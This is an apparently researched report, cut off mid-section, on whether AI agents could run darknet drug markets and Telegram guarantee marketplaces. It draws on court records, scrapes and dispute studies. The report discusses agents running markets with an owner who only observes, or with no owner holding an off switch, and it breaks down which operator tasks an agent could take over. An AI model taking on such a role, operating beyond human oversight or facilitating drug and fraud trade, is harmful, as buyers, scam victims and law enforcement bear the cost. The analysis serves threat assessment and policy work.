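# Could autonomous AI agents operate illicit online marketplaces, and what would stop them?

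## What is an illicit online marketplace, and what would it mean for an AI agent to run one?

An illicit online marketplace is a website, or a set of channels on a messaging app, where strangers trade drugs, stolen data, hacking tools and criminal services. Independent vendors supply the goods. The marketplace's operator admits vendors, holds buyers' payments until the goods arrive, decides disputes and keeps a commission on each sale.

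An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Nearly all the work of running an illicit marketplace is writing code, moving digital money and answering messages, which raises the question of whether an agent could do it.

### The life of one order

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, was the model for later markets. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) explains how it worked by following an imaginary buyer, Bob, through a purchase from a vendor, Sarah.

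Bob first needs Tor, a network that passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Outsiders can locate the machine behind an ordinary web address, but Bob's computer and the market's server connect at a meeting point inside Tor, and neither Bob nor the operator can see where the other is. A darknet market is a trading site that people can reach only through such a network and where vendors list mostly illegal goods.

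Bob also needs cryptocurrency, digital money that people send to each other without a bank. A shared ledger, the blockchain, records the payments. Silk Road accepted only bitcoin, whose public ledger shows account codes (addresses) instead of names. Bitcoin is less anonymous than many users assumed because, as Christin pointed out, the exchanges that swap it for cash know who their customers are, so a name can often be matched to an address.

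Then Bob pays the operator, who holds the money in escrow until Bob confirms the order or the operator decides a dispute. Sarah packs the goods, posts them and marks the order as shipped. When the parcel comes, Bob "finalizes" the order by telling the site to release the money to Sarah, and he rates her from one to five. If Bob forgets, the software finalizes the order for him after a set time.

The operator takes the commission out of the sale. Silk Road's January 2012 schedule set it at 10% of the first $50 of an item's price and 8.5% of the next $100, with lower rates above that. On a $100 item, the operator kept $9.25 ($5 plus $4.25) and Sarah got $90.75. Christin estimated that the commission averaged about 7.4% of the price across the whole site.

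Later markets mostly kept the same design and changed the details. Incognito Market, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024, charged vendors an admission fee and a flat 5% of each sale, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026). Users deposited cryptocurrency in an internal "Incognito Bank". When an order was complete, the market transferred the price, less its fee, from the buyer's account to the vendor's.

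The operator never touches the drugs. Sarah finds the supply, writes the listing, sets the price and takes the risk of mailing the drugs. When an order goes well, the operator only has to do the bookkeeping, and ordinary software already did much of this in 2012. Most orders did seem to go well. Of the 184,804 ratings that Christin collected, 97.8% were fours or fives and 1.4% were ones or twos. As Christin warned, these figures overstate how well orders went, because people rate generously online and deals that bypassed escrow, where he suspected most of the scams took place, left no ratings.

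Escrow matters because buyers and sellers can't sue each other. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of a criminal forum whose members sell tools for disguising malware, treats the forum's system of guarantors and moderators as a substitute for contract law. Guarantors hold the buyer's money and judge disputes, and their involvement makes an unfamiliar vendor more credible. Moderators close the threads of vendors who avoid the guarantors, and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them.

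The substitute fails when a vendor or the operator commits fraud. Silk Road let vendors with more than 35 successful sales and over a month on the site ask buyers to release payment before delivery. In April 2012, a vendor of one of the site's five best-selling items cut the price by about 20% ahead of a sales promotion, then left abruptly, and forum users suspected that many prepaid orders would never arrive. The operator is best placed to steal because users have to trust the operator with the money in escrow. In an exit scam, the operator closes the market and keeps that money. Incognito's operator, Rui-Siang Lin, took at least $1 million of users' deposits when he shut the site, then threatened to publish the records of buyers and vendors who did not pay him.

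### Darknet markets, fraud shops and guarantee marketplaces

Silk Road was the first marketplace to combine Tor with bitcoin escrow. Earlier drug sites had taken payment through companies such as PayPal and Western Union, which left a trail for the police. When the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, it had 3,877 vendor accounts and 146,946 buyer accounts, according to the criminal complaint that PBS summarised. Successors followed quickly, but few lasted long. The operators of Evolution disappeared with about $12 million in March 2015. Police seized AlphaBay, then the largest market, in 2017. Empire Market opened in 2018 and handled more than four million transactions before it closed in 2020. One of its two creators was sentenced to 40 years in prison in October 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison*, 2026).

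A fraud shop is a simpler business in which the operator is the only vendor, selling stolen card numbers, logins or personal records. No neutral party holds the money, and only the seller can hear a complaint. An agent running a fraud shop would buy and price stock and occasionally refund a customer, but it would not have to settle disputes between buyers and other vendors.

Guarantee marketplaces developed outside Tor. Each is a set of channels on a messaging app, usually Telegram, where an operator holds payments between criminal sellers and their customers. The customers are mostly professional criminals, many of them running investment and romance scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. A typical order might be for a fake investment website that looks like a real brokerage. The scammer pays the operator, who passes the money to the vendor once the work is done, as US attorney Jeanine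 Pirro explained in Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* (2026).

The largest of these was Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. Elliptic, a London company that traces cryptocurrency payments, exposed it in July 2024, and Telegram shut it down in May 2025. Much of its business moved to a rival, Xinbi Guarantee, which had started around 2022. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) cites a count of more than 4,600 vendors selling there in early September 2026. Vendors offered money laundering, stolen personal data and deepfake tools, and took payment in USDT, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Tether, the company that issues USDT, can freeze the balance at a given address. In September 2026, the US government sanctioned Xinbi and seized its Telegram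 channels.

An AI agent would have less to build if it ran a guarantee marketplace rather than a darknet market. A darknet market's operator has to build and defend a website, while a guarantee marketplace uses a messaging company's software and a stablecoin issuer's currency. But either of those companies can cut the marketplace off.

### How large the marketplaces are

Guarantee marketplaces have handled far more money than darknet markets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) puts Xinbi's total above $24 billion, and Elliptic puts Huione Guarantee's above $31 billion. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that nearly $2.6 billion flowed to darknet markets in 2025, as reported in CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026).

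| Marketplace | Amount | Period | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | $1.2 million a month | February to July 2012 | Sales, estimated from buyers' ratings | Christin |
| Silk Road | $1.2 billion | 2011 to 2013 | Sales alleged in the criminal complaint | PBS |
| Empire Market | Over $430 million | 2018 to 2020 | All transactions on the site | U.S. Department of Justice |
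| Incognito Market | Over $105 million | October 2020 to March 2024 | Drug sales only | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Darknet markets together | Nearly $2.6 billion | 2025 | Cryptocurrency that Chainalysis could trace | CybersecAsia |
| Huione Guarantee | Over $31 billion | Until it went offline | Cryptocurrency received | Elliptic |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Over $24 billion | About 2022 to September 2026 | Cryptocurrency and ordinary money | U.S. Department of the Treasury |

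These amounts are not directly comparable, because Xinbi's total covers more than four years and the darknet figure covers one. Spread evenly, Xinbi's $24 billion comes to between $5 billion and $6 billion a year, which is about twice the yearly flow to darknet markets, not nine times. The total for laundering services also presumably includes the money laundered as well as the vendor's fee, whereas a drug sale adds only the price of the drugs.

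The figures are also estimates, because tracing companies have to judge which addresses belong to which marketplace. For Xinbi, TRM Labs, a competitor of Elliptic, gave a figure of over $36 billion, about 50% more than the government's number, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The scope of the $2.6 billion is also a little unclear. CybersecAsia describes it as money going to darknet markets, while a summary of the same research on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website includes payments to drug vendors. The $2.6 billion probably misses some trade, since markets increasingly use Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to resist tracing.

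Totals for older markets are also uncertain. Elliptic calls Huione more than 25 times larger than Silk Road and AlphaBay combined, which implies that the two handled less than about $1.25 billion together. The complaint gave nearly that much for Silk Road alone. Bitcoin's price rose many times over while Silk Road operated, so a dollar total depends heavily on the conversion date. Still, it is safe to say that a successful darknet market has handled hundreds of millions of dollars over its life, and the two big guarantee marketplaces have handled tens of billions each.

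### Three degrees of automation

An agent operator is an AI agent that makes the decisions a marketplace's operator would make: which goods to allow, whom to admit or expel, and who gets the money in a dispute. Bookkeeping alone is not enough, since ordinary software does that. Prosecutors wrote that Lin had "ultimate decision-making authority over every aspect" of Incognito. He supervised paid staff. In January 2022 he announced that vendors could sell opiates. In September 2022 a 27-year-old in Arkansas died after taking pills from the site that contained fentanyl. In March 2024 Lin decided to close the market and take the deposits.

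Short of that, a person runs the market and uses AI as a tool to write code, translate listings or draft replies to buyers, much as a lawful web shop might. This is almost certainly possible. The important questions are how much labour it saves and whether it lets people run a market who could not have managed one before. Incognito's commissions paid for salaries as well as servers, so an operator who can do without staff has lower costs, and also fewer colleagues who might talk to the police. But a person still makes the decisions, and investigators can look for that person as they do now.

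An agent operator may also have an owner, a person or group who starts the agent and takes its profits but leaves the daily decisions to it. The market then depends heavily on the agent's competence, because a wrong ruling or a successful trick by a vendor loses money immediately, and because buyers and vendors must be willing to trust the agent with their deposits. The owner can still go to prison, and can still order an exit scam. But arresting the owner may achieve less than arresting Lin or the creators of Empire did, because the agent could keep running the market as long as its servers stay up and its bills are paid.

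The boundary between these two cases depends on which decisions a person keeps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the fourth level, the user is an approver, and the agent consults them when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. A market has an agent operator if the person only observes. If the agent needs a person's approval for every disputed payment and every expulsion, the market still has a human operator, even if the agent does all the other work.

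Even the fifth level assumes that someone holds the off switch. If an agent has no owner, nobody holds that switch or collects the profits. This could happen if the owner died or abandoned the agent, a possibility that *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses for agents that hold their own funds. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that pay for their own operation as a near-term possibility, but notes that today's agents typically run on computing power and tools that a person provides.

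A market with no human owner would have no one at the top to arrest or to deter with a 40-year sentence. But its vendors would still be people who have to post parcels, and the agent would still need computing power, a server, a model to run on and a currency that its customers accept. Each of these is a possible chokepoint, a service or person that the marketplace depends on and through which outsiders can disrupt it. Besides the agent's skill at running it, the market's survival would depend largely on how many of those suppliers noticed what they were serving and how easily the agent could replace the ones that cut it off.

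## What do scraped markets and court records show about the work of running one?

Most of what outsiders know about running a darknet market comes from scrapes and court records. A scrape is an automated copy of a market's public pages, which researchers use to estimate the market's sales. Court records (indictments, plea agreements and sentencing papers) are less systematic, since they cover only people the police caught, but they are better evidence of who did the work.

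### How researchers scrape a market

To scrape a market, researchers log in as ordinary buyers and run a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page. Another program then extracts titles, prices, vendor names and reviews, and removes duplicates. A scrape can take days because Tor is slow and an operator who notices one account loading thousands of pages is likely to block it.

Most markets do not publish their sales, so researchers usually count reviews instead. If a $50 item has 20 reviews, they infer at least 20 sales and $1,000 of revenue. Christin estimated Silk Road's sales this way, and in 2015 he and Kyle Soska applied the method to a group of competing markets. Vendors change their prices, and some set an absurdly high "holding price" when an item is out of stock, so Soska and Christin matched each review to the price scraped closest to its date. They also checked their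 data against trial evidence, criminal complaints and leaked pages, according to *Measurement by Proxy* (2022), a study by Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues of how accurate such measurements are.

Many researchers use the Darknet Market Archives, a collection of raw pages from 99 markets that Branwen and colleagues published in 2015, instead of scraping markets themselves. The raw pages need a lot of cleaning. Boekhout, Blokland and Takes (2023) cleaned those from one market, Evolution, for *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)*. The 96 copies of Evolution's forum contained about 5.2 million saved pages of discussion, mostly repeats, which they reduced to just over 500,000 posts. The 115 copies of its marketplace yielded more than 80,000 listings.

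Some of the operator's work is visible in this data. Evolution's forum displayed a title beside each username, and the titles included Administrator, Market Moderator, Forum Moderator and Public Relations, so the staff had evidently divided up the work. Staff also banned users, some of whom probably registered again under the same name, since in 38 cases two or three forum accounts shared a username. Somebody also had to choose the rules, even where software could apply them. In May 2014, for example, Evolution replaced its old vendor ranks, which depended only on the number of sales, with five levels that also took account of revenue and buyers' feedback.

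The reasons for these decisions are harder to find. The scraper probably couldn't enter the parts of the forum closed to ordinary users, and it had no access to private messages. Boekhout and colleagues even had to guess which forum accounts and shops belonged to the same vendor, by matching usernames.

### How much a scrape misses

Only 0.05% of the Evolution files were empty, broken or otherwise useless, but this figure leaves out pages the scraper never reached.

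Cuevas and colleagues measured how much scraping missed on one market, Hansa, a smaller rival of AlphaBay. They successfully scraped it 14 times between late 2015 and mid-2017. After the Dutch police took Hansa down in July 2017, they compared their copies with the market's own database. Together, the scrapes had caught 51% of the listings, 59% of the reviews and 74% of the active vendors.

The revenue estimate was worse. From the scrapes, Cuevas and colleagues calculated that Hansa had sold $13.1 million of goods over its life. The database gave $50.1 million, almost four times as much. For March 2017 they could follow the error step by step:

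- The reviews they had scraped implied sales of $1.18 million.
- All the reviews in the database implied $2.55 million.
- Counting orders that buyers never reviewed raised this to $3.36 million.
- Counting orders for several units at once raised it to $3.71 million.
- Adding shipping charges gave the true total of $3.85 million.

So about half of the shortfall came from pages the scraper missed, and most of the rest from buyers who left no review.

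The listings the scraper missed were also more expensive, with a median price of $66, against $30 for those it caught. The scrapes covered about 77% of listings for digital goods but only about 35% of those for cannabis, which made Hansa look more like a fraud market and less like a drug market than it was. Studies that rely on a single scrape probably miss much more. In the researchers' simulated markets, one scrape typically caught about 14% of the pages, and two caught about 30%.

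The share of sales that published estimates miss probably differs between markets, so multiplying every estimate by four would be a mistake. Silk Road reportedly pushed its buyers hard to leave reviews, so Christin's method should have missed fewer sales there than it would have at Hansa. Dream Market deleted reviews after 150 days, so a researcher who scraped it once a year would have missed most of them.

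Without a seized database, researchers have to estimate how much their scrapes missed, and they use a method from wildlife biology. Suppose one scrape finds 1,000 listings, a later one also finds 1,000, and 500 listings appear in both. Each scrape then seems to catch half of the market, which would hold about 2,000 listings (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 500). Soska and Christin used the Schnabel estimator, which extends this method to many scrapes. When Cuevas and colleagues tested it on simulated markets, its estimates were off by 46% to 60% on average. An estimator that allows for listings appearing and disappearing had an average error of 8% when scrapes were frequent and extensive, but 50% when each scrape was small. Sales figures from scrapes are therefore best read as minimums, and how far they fall below actual sales is uncertain.

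Even the police's copy of Hansa's database lacked 47% of the order records, because the market deleted old data as it went along. Cuevas and colleagues set aside 119,420 of the 312,128 surviving records because no payment was attached, the vendor had declined the order or the buyer had received a refund. These failed orders leave no reviews, although some presumably took up the staff's time.

### Who did the work, and what they earned

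Ross Ulbricht, who owned Silk Road, employed at least three people by 2013. Site administrators Andrew Jones and Gary Davis watched for problems on the market, answered customers' questions and resolved disputes. Peter Nash, the main moderator of the discussion forum, advised users on how to do business on the site and reported serious problems to his superiors. Ulbricht paid people in these roles about $50,000 to $75,000 a year, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors cited weekly reports that all three sent him, according to Forbes's *Feds Indict Three More Alleged Employees Of Silk Road's Dread Pirate Roberts*. Nash later pleaded guilty, according to the DEA's *Australian Man Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015).

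AlphaBay had a larger staff and more specialised jobs. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, which summarises the court papers, puts it at eight to ten people. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of its founder, Alexandre Cazes, prosecutors described the jobs:

- A security administrator helped Cazes protect and update the site, and had partial control over users' accounts.
- Moderators settled disputes. They could refund buyers' payments and restore a user's access to the site.
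- "Scam watchers" looked for attempts to defraud users, such as fake login pages.
- A public relations manager posted news on the forum and on Reddit, and helped users with their problems.

Cazes made the final decisions on disputes, account deletions and pay. His moderators ruled on ordinary cases, and he could overrule them. A person would supervise an agent in roughly the same way if it needed approval only for difficult cases.

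Cazes died in custody in Thailand before any trial, so no court tested these allegations against him. But two of his employees were convicted, and their cases fit the description. Bryan Herrell was paid in bitcoin to work as a moderator and scam watcher, according to the US Department of Justice's *Colorado Man Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison for Moderating Disputes*. He settled more than 20,000 disputes, the department told reporters (Engadget's *AlphaBay dark web moderator sentenced to 11 years in prison*). Even if he worked every day that AlphaBay was open, that would be about 20 disputes a day, or 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

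Ronald Wheeler, the public relations specialist, promoted AlphaBay on Reddit from May 2015 until it closed. He also moderated its forums, mediated disputes and gave users non-technical help, so the jobs overlapped more than the list of titles suggests. The US Department of Justice's *AlphaBay spokesperson sentenced to federal prison* does not give his salary, but a judge ordered him to forfeit about $140,000 in cash and bitcoin. Over his 25 months at AlphaBay, that is about $66,000 a year, within the range that Silk Road paid. The comparison is rough because bitcoin's price rose sharply in those years and he had presumably spent some of his pay.

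The number of users per employee is less certain. The DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017) cites an AlphaBay staff member's claim that the market had over 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors. The vendor figure looks high, since Silk Road had fewer than 4,000 vendors when it closed and Empire Market had about 5,000. It may include every vendor who ever registered.

The figures for Empire are firmer, because one of its owners, Raheim Hamilton, admitted them in the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*. Hamilton and his partner, Thomas Pavey, designed the site, advertised it and dealt with technical problems. Hamilton also hired and supervised the moderators, about five over time, and sometimes ruled on disputes himself. Empire averaged about 4,300 transactions a day. The plea agreement does not give the number of disputes, but if 1% of transactions had led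 to a dispute, the moderators would have faced 43 a day, or about nine each with all five at work.

Hamilton and Pavey, the owners, had little to invent because they modeled Empire's look and operation on AlphaBay, where Hamilton had sold counterfeit money. They advertised Empire as an AlphaBay "clone". They kept the profits, and they seem to have still had much of the money when the police caught them. Hamilton agreed to forfeit about 1,230 bitcoin and Pavey about 1,584, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

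Incognito Market also had a single owner and paid employees, so the pattern of one or two owners and a small staff held from 2013 to 2024. But all these cases ended in arrests. A market whose operator worked alone, or never got caught, would leave no such record, so the typical staff may be smaller than in these cases.

Wages were small compared with commissions. At the 2012 sales rate of $1.2 million a month, Silk Road's 7.4% commission brought in about $89,000 a month. The three known salaries totaled $12,500 to $18,750 a month, or 14% to 21% of that. Sales had probably grown by 2013, which would make the share smaller. Investigators estimated that AlphaBay earned $9 million to $18 million in commissions on bitcoin sales between May 2015 and February 2017. Eight to ten employees on Silk Road salaries would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million over those 22 months, or 4% to 15% of the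 commissions.

An agent that replaced every employee would therefore raise an established owner's profits only modestly. The saving would matter more to someone who is starting a market and has no money to pay staff.

### The operator's tasks

The scrapes and court records give evidence of nine tasks, from keeping the servers running to managing the staff. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to check for omissions. It lists 28 market features, compiled from earlier research and the researchers' own visits to 23 criminal forums. These forums mostly trade in stolen data and hacking tools rather than drugs, but they face the same problems of trust.

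Most of the 28 features belong to one of the nine tasks. For example, seller verification is part of admitting vendors, and two-factor login is part of security. But the list also includes written trade rules, recurring fees and paid advertisements. Somebody has to decide on these, so setting rules and fees is a tenth task. The list covers only what a visitor can observe, so it leaves out hosting the site and paying the staff.

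| Task | Evidence that someone did it | Who did it | How often (totals divided by days open) | What an error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and servers | Cazes was logged in to restart AlphaBay when police arrested him (Lawfare) | Owners, with a security administrator at AlphaBay | Irregular: outages and updates | About $464,000 of sales for each day offline, at Empire's average |
| Escrow and accounts | AlphaBay held buyers' payments and released them on confirmation (US Department of Justice) | Mostly software; moderators could refund buyers | About 3,100 recorded transfers a day at Hansa | About $108 for an average Empire order; a software flaw could affect every balance |
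| Admitting vendors | AlphaBay required a refundable deposit (US Department of Justice) | Unclear; software could check the deposit | At least 5 new vendors a day at Empire | One dishonest vendor could cheat many buyers, as on Silk Road in April 2012 |
| Moderating listings | About one in eight Hansa listings had been deleted (Cuevas and colleagues) | Scam watchers at AlphaBay; at Hansa, vendors may have deleted many themselves | About 144 new listings a day at Hansa | Buyers' losses until someone removed the listing; no figure |
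| Disputes | Herrell settled over 20,000 (Engadget) | Moderators, with the owner as final judge | About 20 a day for Herrell alone | About $108, if the disputed order was of average size for Empire |
| Customer support | Silk Road's staff answered inquiries (US Department of Justice) | Site administrators; public relations staff at AlphaBay | No figure | No figure |
| Promotion | Wheeler promoted AlphaBay on Reddit (US Department of Justice) | A specialist at AlphaBay; the owners at Empire | No figure | No figure |
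| Security | AlphaBay employed a security administrator (US Department of Justice) | That administrator and Cazes | Constant watching, occasional decisions | Possibly the whole market: police found the server passwords on Cazes's laptop (US Department of Justice) |
| Managing staff | Hamilton hired and supervised moderators (US Department of Justice) | Owners | Weekly reports at Silk Road; hiring was rarer | A dishonest moderator could misdirect refunds |
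| Setting rules and fees | Evolution changed its vendor ranks in May 2014 (Boekhout and colleagues) | Owners, at AlphaBay and Incognito | Rare | Potentially lives: a buyer died months after Incognito began to allow opiates |

Mistakes in the most common decisions cost little. If disputed orders were of average size, a moderator who got one of 20 daily rulings wrong would misdirect about $108 a day. An operator could refund the injured party out of commissions. The errors would do more damage if buyers and vendors noticed a pattern in them or learned how to cause them.

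Owners mostly kept the rare, high-stakes decisions for themselves. They chose the rules, hired the staff and had the final say on security, where a single mistake could send them to prison. Replacing the staff with AI agents is therefore a very different problem from replacing the owner. An owner could measure a moderating agent's error rate over thousands of similar cases, but an agent doing the owner's work would face only a handful of large decisions and have little chance to learn from the bad ones.

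It is harder to say which tasks matter most to a market's success. Campobasso and colleagues counted a forum as successful if they could link at least one arrested or convicted cybercriminal's trade to it. They tested some two dozen features one by one, and only a neutral mediator, meaning administrators who do not trade on their own forum, was significantly more common among the successful forums (p = 0.017). This is weak evidence, because that many tests at their 10% threshold could easily produce one such result by chance. The researchers themselves treat the statistics as a guide for discussion. Still, the finding makes sense, since an administrator who competes with the vendors has a reason to rule against them in disputes.

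There is also some evidence that a newcomer can take over the whole job. The Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa on 20 June 2017 and ran it for a month without users noticing. After AlphaBay went offline in early July, new members joined Hansa at eight times the previous rate, according to Europol figures cited by Lawfare. Running the market evidently did not depend on its founders' personal skill or connections, at least for a month. But the police took over working software and an established customer base, both of which an agent starting a new market would have to build.

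## Could an agent settle disputes and moderate listings?

When the Dutch police secretly ran Hansa in 2017, they had to settle its disputes. Four moderators, who apparently did not notice that their employers had changed, ruled on ordinary disputes and passed the harder ones to the two administrators. A team of officers took turns impersonating the administrators after studying logs of their conversations with moderators and users. In WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*, the officers said they handled these cases more efficiently than the real administrators. "The quality really went up," said Gert Ras, the head of the unit. But the prosecutor Martijn Egberts told the Associated Press (2017) that mediating the frequent disputes "turned out to be a lot of work".

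The police were assessing their own work, but they evidently learned a lot from the logs, which an agent could read much faster. It would be harder for an agent to keep judging well once buyers and vendors had learned how it decides. The police were in control for only 27 days, which may have been too short for anyone to learn how the officers decided and take advantage of it.

### How moderators decided cases

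Buyers on a darknet market have a limited time to dispute a sale. On Agora, which became the largest market after Evolution closed in 2015, the operator released a buyer's payment to the vendor after several weeks unless the buyer contested the sale, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017). Agora offered mediation for contested sales. The buyer therefore had to make a case to stop the payment.

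Market staff mostly heard these cases in private, so outsiders have seen few of the rulings. Criminal forums handle disputes more openly. In *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, Wixey studied three of them in 2022: Exploit, XSS and BreachForums, whose members trade stolen data, malware and access to hacked networks. A member who feels cheated opens a thread, names the accused and posts evidence, such as chat logs and payment records. A moderator asks for any missing evidence and gives the accused a deadline to reply, commonly 24 hours.

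The accused rarely pay. More often they contest the claim or ignore it, and those who ignore it may be banned. In a contested case, the moderator can find for either side or close the case for lack of evidence. Some moderators choose a compromise, as when one on Exploit told the accused to return half of the money. Bans seemed to be the most common outcome, and sometimes moderators later banned the accuser for scamming too.

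The evidence was thin. Of the 250 most recent reports that Wixey examined, 39% included screenshots and 53% contained only a written account. In the other 8%, the accuser restricted access to the evidence or offered to send it privately. Written accounts and screenshots both come from someone with money at stake, and anyone can edit a screenshot. The 588 claims that mentioned an amount totaled about $2.5 million. Most were small, with a median between $200 and $600 on each forum, but a few exceeded $100,000.

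The best evidence about disputes on darknet markets is what users wrote on the forums. *We must work together for the good of all* (Cheung, 2019) analysed 897 posts from Tochka and Wall Street Market, two of the three most popular markets at the time. Scams were by far the most common source of conflict. Vendors talked buyers into paying outside escrow or releasing the money early, and some sent links to fake courier websites showing a parcel in transit. Buyers also cheated. One vendor described a buyer who reported a problem just before delivery, received the package, denied receiving it and had the order cancelled. Other buyers demanded free product in exchange for removing a bad review.

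Cheung chose posts to show the variety of conflicts, so we can't use them to estimate how often each kind occurred. They show that staff found some cases easy. When a vendor took down all his listings and asked a new buyer to release payment before shipping, staff cancelled the order almost immediately. Buyers who had paid outside escrow got little sympathy, and a manager at one market complained that these buyers wanted staff "to become darknet cops". An agent could handle both kinds of case by checking the payment record. It would have much more trouble with the buyer who denied receiving the package, because the market has no record of what was delivered.

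Many conflicts never reach a moderator. Morselli, Décary-Hétu and colleagues (2017) studied forum discussions between vendors and buyers in *Conflict Management in Illicit Drug Cryptomarkets*. They found that people also put up with losses, took their business elsewhere, negotiated, made threats or publicly shamed the other side, but they found no violence. An arbitrator's mistakes would matter less on a market where users can warn each other about cheats, provided the warnings are honest.

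Buyers also seem to value an arbitrator more for large orders than for small ones. AlphaBay's vendors could offer escrow or ask for payment in advance, and about 80% of the drug listings studied in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) offered escrow. The study used 466,714 transactions to compare listings that the same vendor posted at about the same time. Listings with escrow sold about 5.4 fewer items each than those without, a large difference given that the average listing sold about 15. Escrow was associated with higher sales only for orders above about $1,100.

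Andrei and colleagues suggest that buyers rely on a vendor's reputation for small orders, and that escrow may even weaken trust between regular trading partners. Vendors were not assigned to escrow at random, so other differences between the listings could explain part of the gap. But the result for large orders makes sense, because a vendor has more reason to run off with $5,000 than with $50. For the same reason, people have the most to gain from lying in the disputes where buyers most want a good arbitrator.

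### Banned goods

Even markets that sell heroin have rules about what vendors may list. Crowder and Lansiquot (2021), in *Darknet Data Mining*, reported that every market they scraped had strict rules on guns, child sexual exploitation material and murder for hire. Such rules are common but not universal, since the US Department of Justice includes guns among the goods sold on AlphaBay. Operators also add bans in response to events. *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19* (2020) reports that Monopoly's moderators banned listings for fake COVID-19 vaccines.

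Hansa banned fentanyl after one of the site's staff started a discussion about the drug, according to Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch police team (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). The police, posing as the administrators, gave their own opinions in the discussion, and many users supported the ban. An agent could hold a discussion like that, but its judgment would be hard to test, as with an owner's other rare decisions.

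Applying a rule to listings is a more promising job for an agent than settling disputes. The agent can read the listing, doesn't have to choose between two people's stories, and can restore a listing it removed by mistake. If an agent wrongly flagged 5% of Hansa's 144 or so new listings a day, a person would have about seven to check.

Missed listings are a bigger problem, because vendors adapt. Exploit and XSS publicly banned discussion of ransomware in 2021, after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, drew attention to the forums. According to Wixey, ransomware groups kept recruiting there by advertising for "pentesters", the usual word for people who test a company's security with its permission. A language model could probably learn that euphemism, but vendors would see which posts disappeared and switch to another. A model also couldn't tell from a listing whether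 a pill contains fentanyl.

An agent would also need to know which rules the operator wants enforced. Tochka and Wall Street Market both banned deals outside the market, yet Cheung found that many reputable vendors put contact details for private messaging apps in their profiles. Software could easily find those details, but if the market expelled everyone who posted them, it would lose some of its best vendors and the commissions on their sales.

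Bans are a weak punishment when a new account costs little. Wixey noticed a couple of serial scammers who paid another registration fee after a ban and started again. An agent might be better than human staff at spotting them. Cheung describes a buyer who, after being scammed, exposed more than a hundred accounts as fakes or scammers, in some cases by matching encryption keys and comparing the writing in reviews. An agent could make the same comparisons for every account on the market.

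### What eBay's disputes show

Lawful marketplaces provide a better measure of how well software can judge disputes. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) trained a program on 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which a human arbitrator had ruled for the buyer or the seller. The program used 937 pieces of information about each case, including the type of complaint, both parties' histories and their messages.

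Of the wins the program predicted, 89% matched the arbitrator's ruling (its precision), and it found 88% of the actual wins (its recall). A program that always ruled for the seller would have been right 59.6% of the time. The researchers did not measure how often two human arbitrators agree, but a team leader at eBay told them that agreement would be high, which is why eBay gives each case to only one person.

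These scores don't reflect the full difficulty of settling disputes. Tsurel and colleagues excluded settlements, partial refunds and technical rulings, so the program never had to devise a compromise. It also learned to match the arbitrators' rulings, which may have been wrong. If a liar fooled the arbitrators, the program would have treated the mistaken ruling as correct.

On the other hand, the program handled language crudely, and current language models understand an argument between a buyer and a seller far better. In one eBay case, a buyer complained that a bag described as "large" was too small. The arbitrator ruled for the seller because the listing had given the exact measurements. A language model should have little trouble with such a case. It may refuse to arbitrate a dispute over cocaine, but a refusal would not show whether it could do the work.

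Another eBay case depended on information from outside the conversation. A buyer paid $142.99 for a phone, then said the box had arrived empty and sent photos. The seller had been on eBay for more than 12 years and had been in over 2,000 disputes. The arbitrator ruled against the buyer after finding eight open cases in which the same person had reported an empty box for similar items. On a darknet market, the buyer could have used a different account for each claim, making the pattern harder to detect.

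| Question for the arbitrator | Evidence on eBay | Evidence on a darknet market |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parcel arrive? | A carrier's tracking record | The vendor's tracking link, which may lead to a fake courier site |
| Has this person cheated before? | A long account history, often with a payment card on file | The history of an account that its owner can abandon |
| What did the two sides agree? | Their messages on the site | On Hansa, messages that the site encrypted for the recipient |
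| Was the product as described? | The listing, messages and photos | The same, but a photo can't show a drug's purity |

An arbitrator on a darknet market can ask for more evidence but can't make anyone provide it. It also can't safely treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, because honest people have good reason to withhold evidence that would prove them right. A vendor who produces a postal receipt may reveal where he posts his parcels, and a buyer who proves that a package never came may have to disclose an address. Members of criminal forums who reported scams often gave away email addresses, payment details and sometimes IP addresses, which Wixey recommends to investigators as a source of intelligence.

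### When a false claim pays

Suppose that a buyer receives an order and then claims it never came. Let v be the value of the order, p the chance that the arbitrator believes the lie, and c what the buyer loses if it does not. The lie pays, on average, when

p·v > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently p > c / (v + c).

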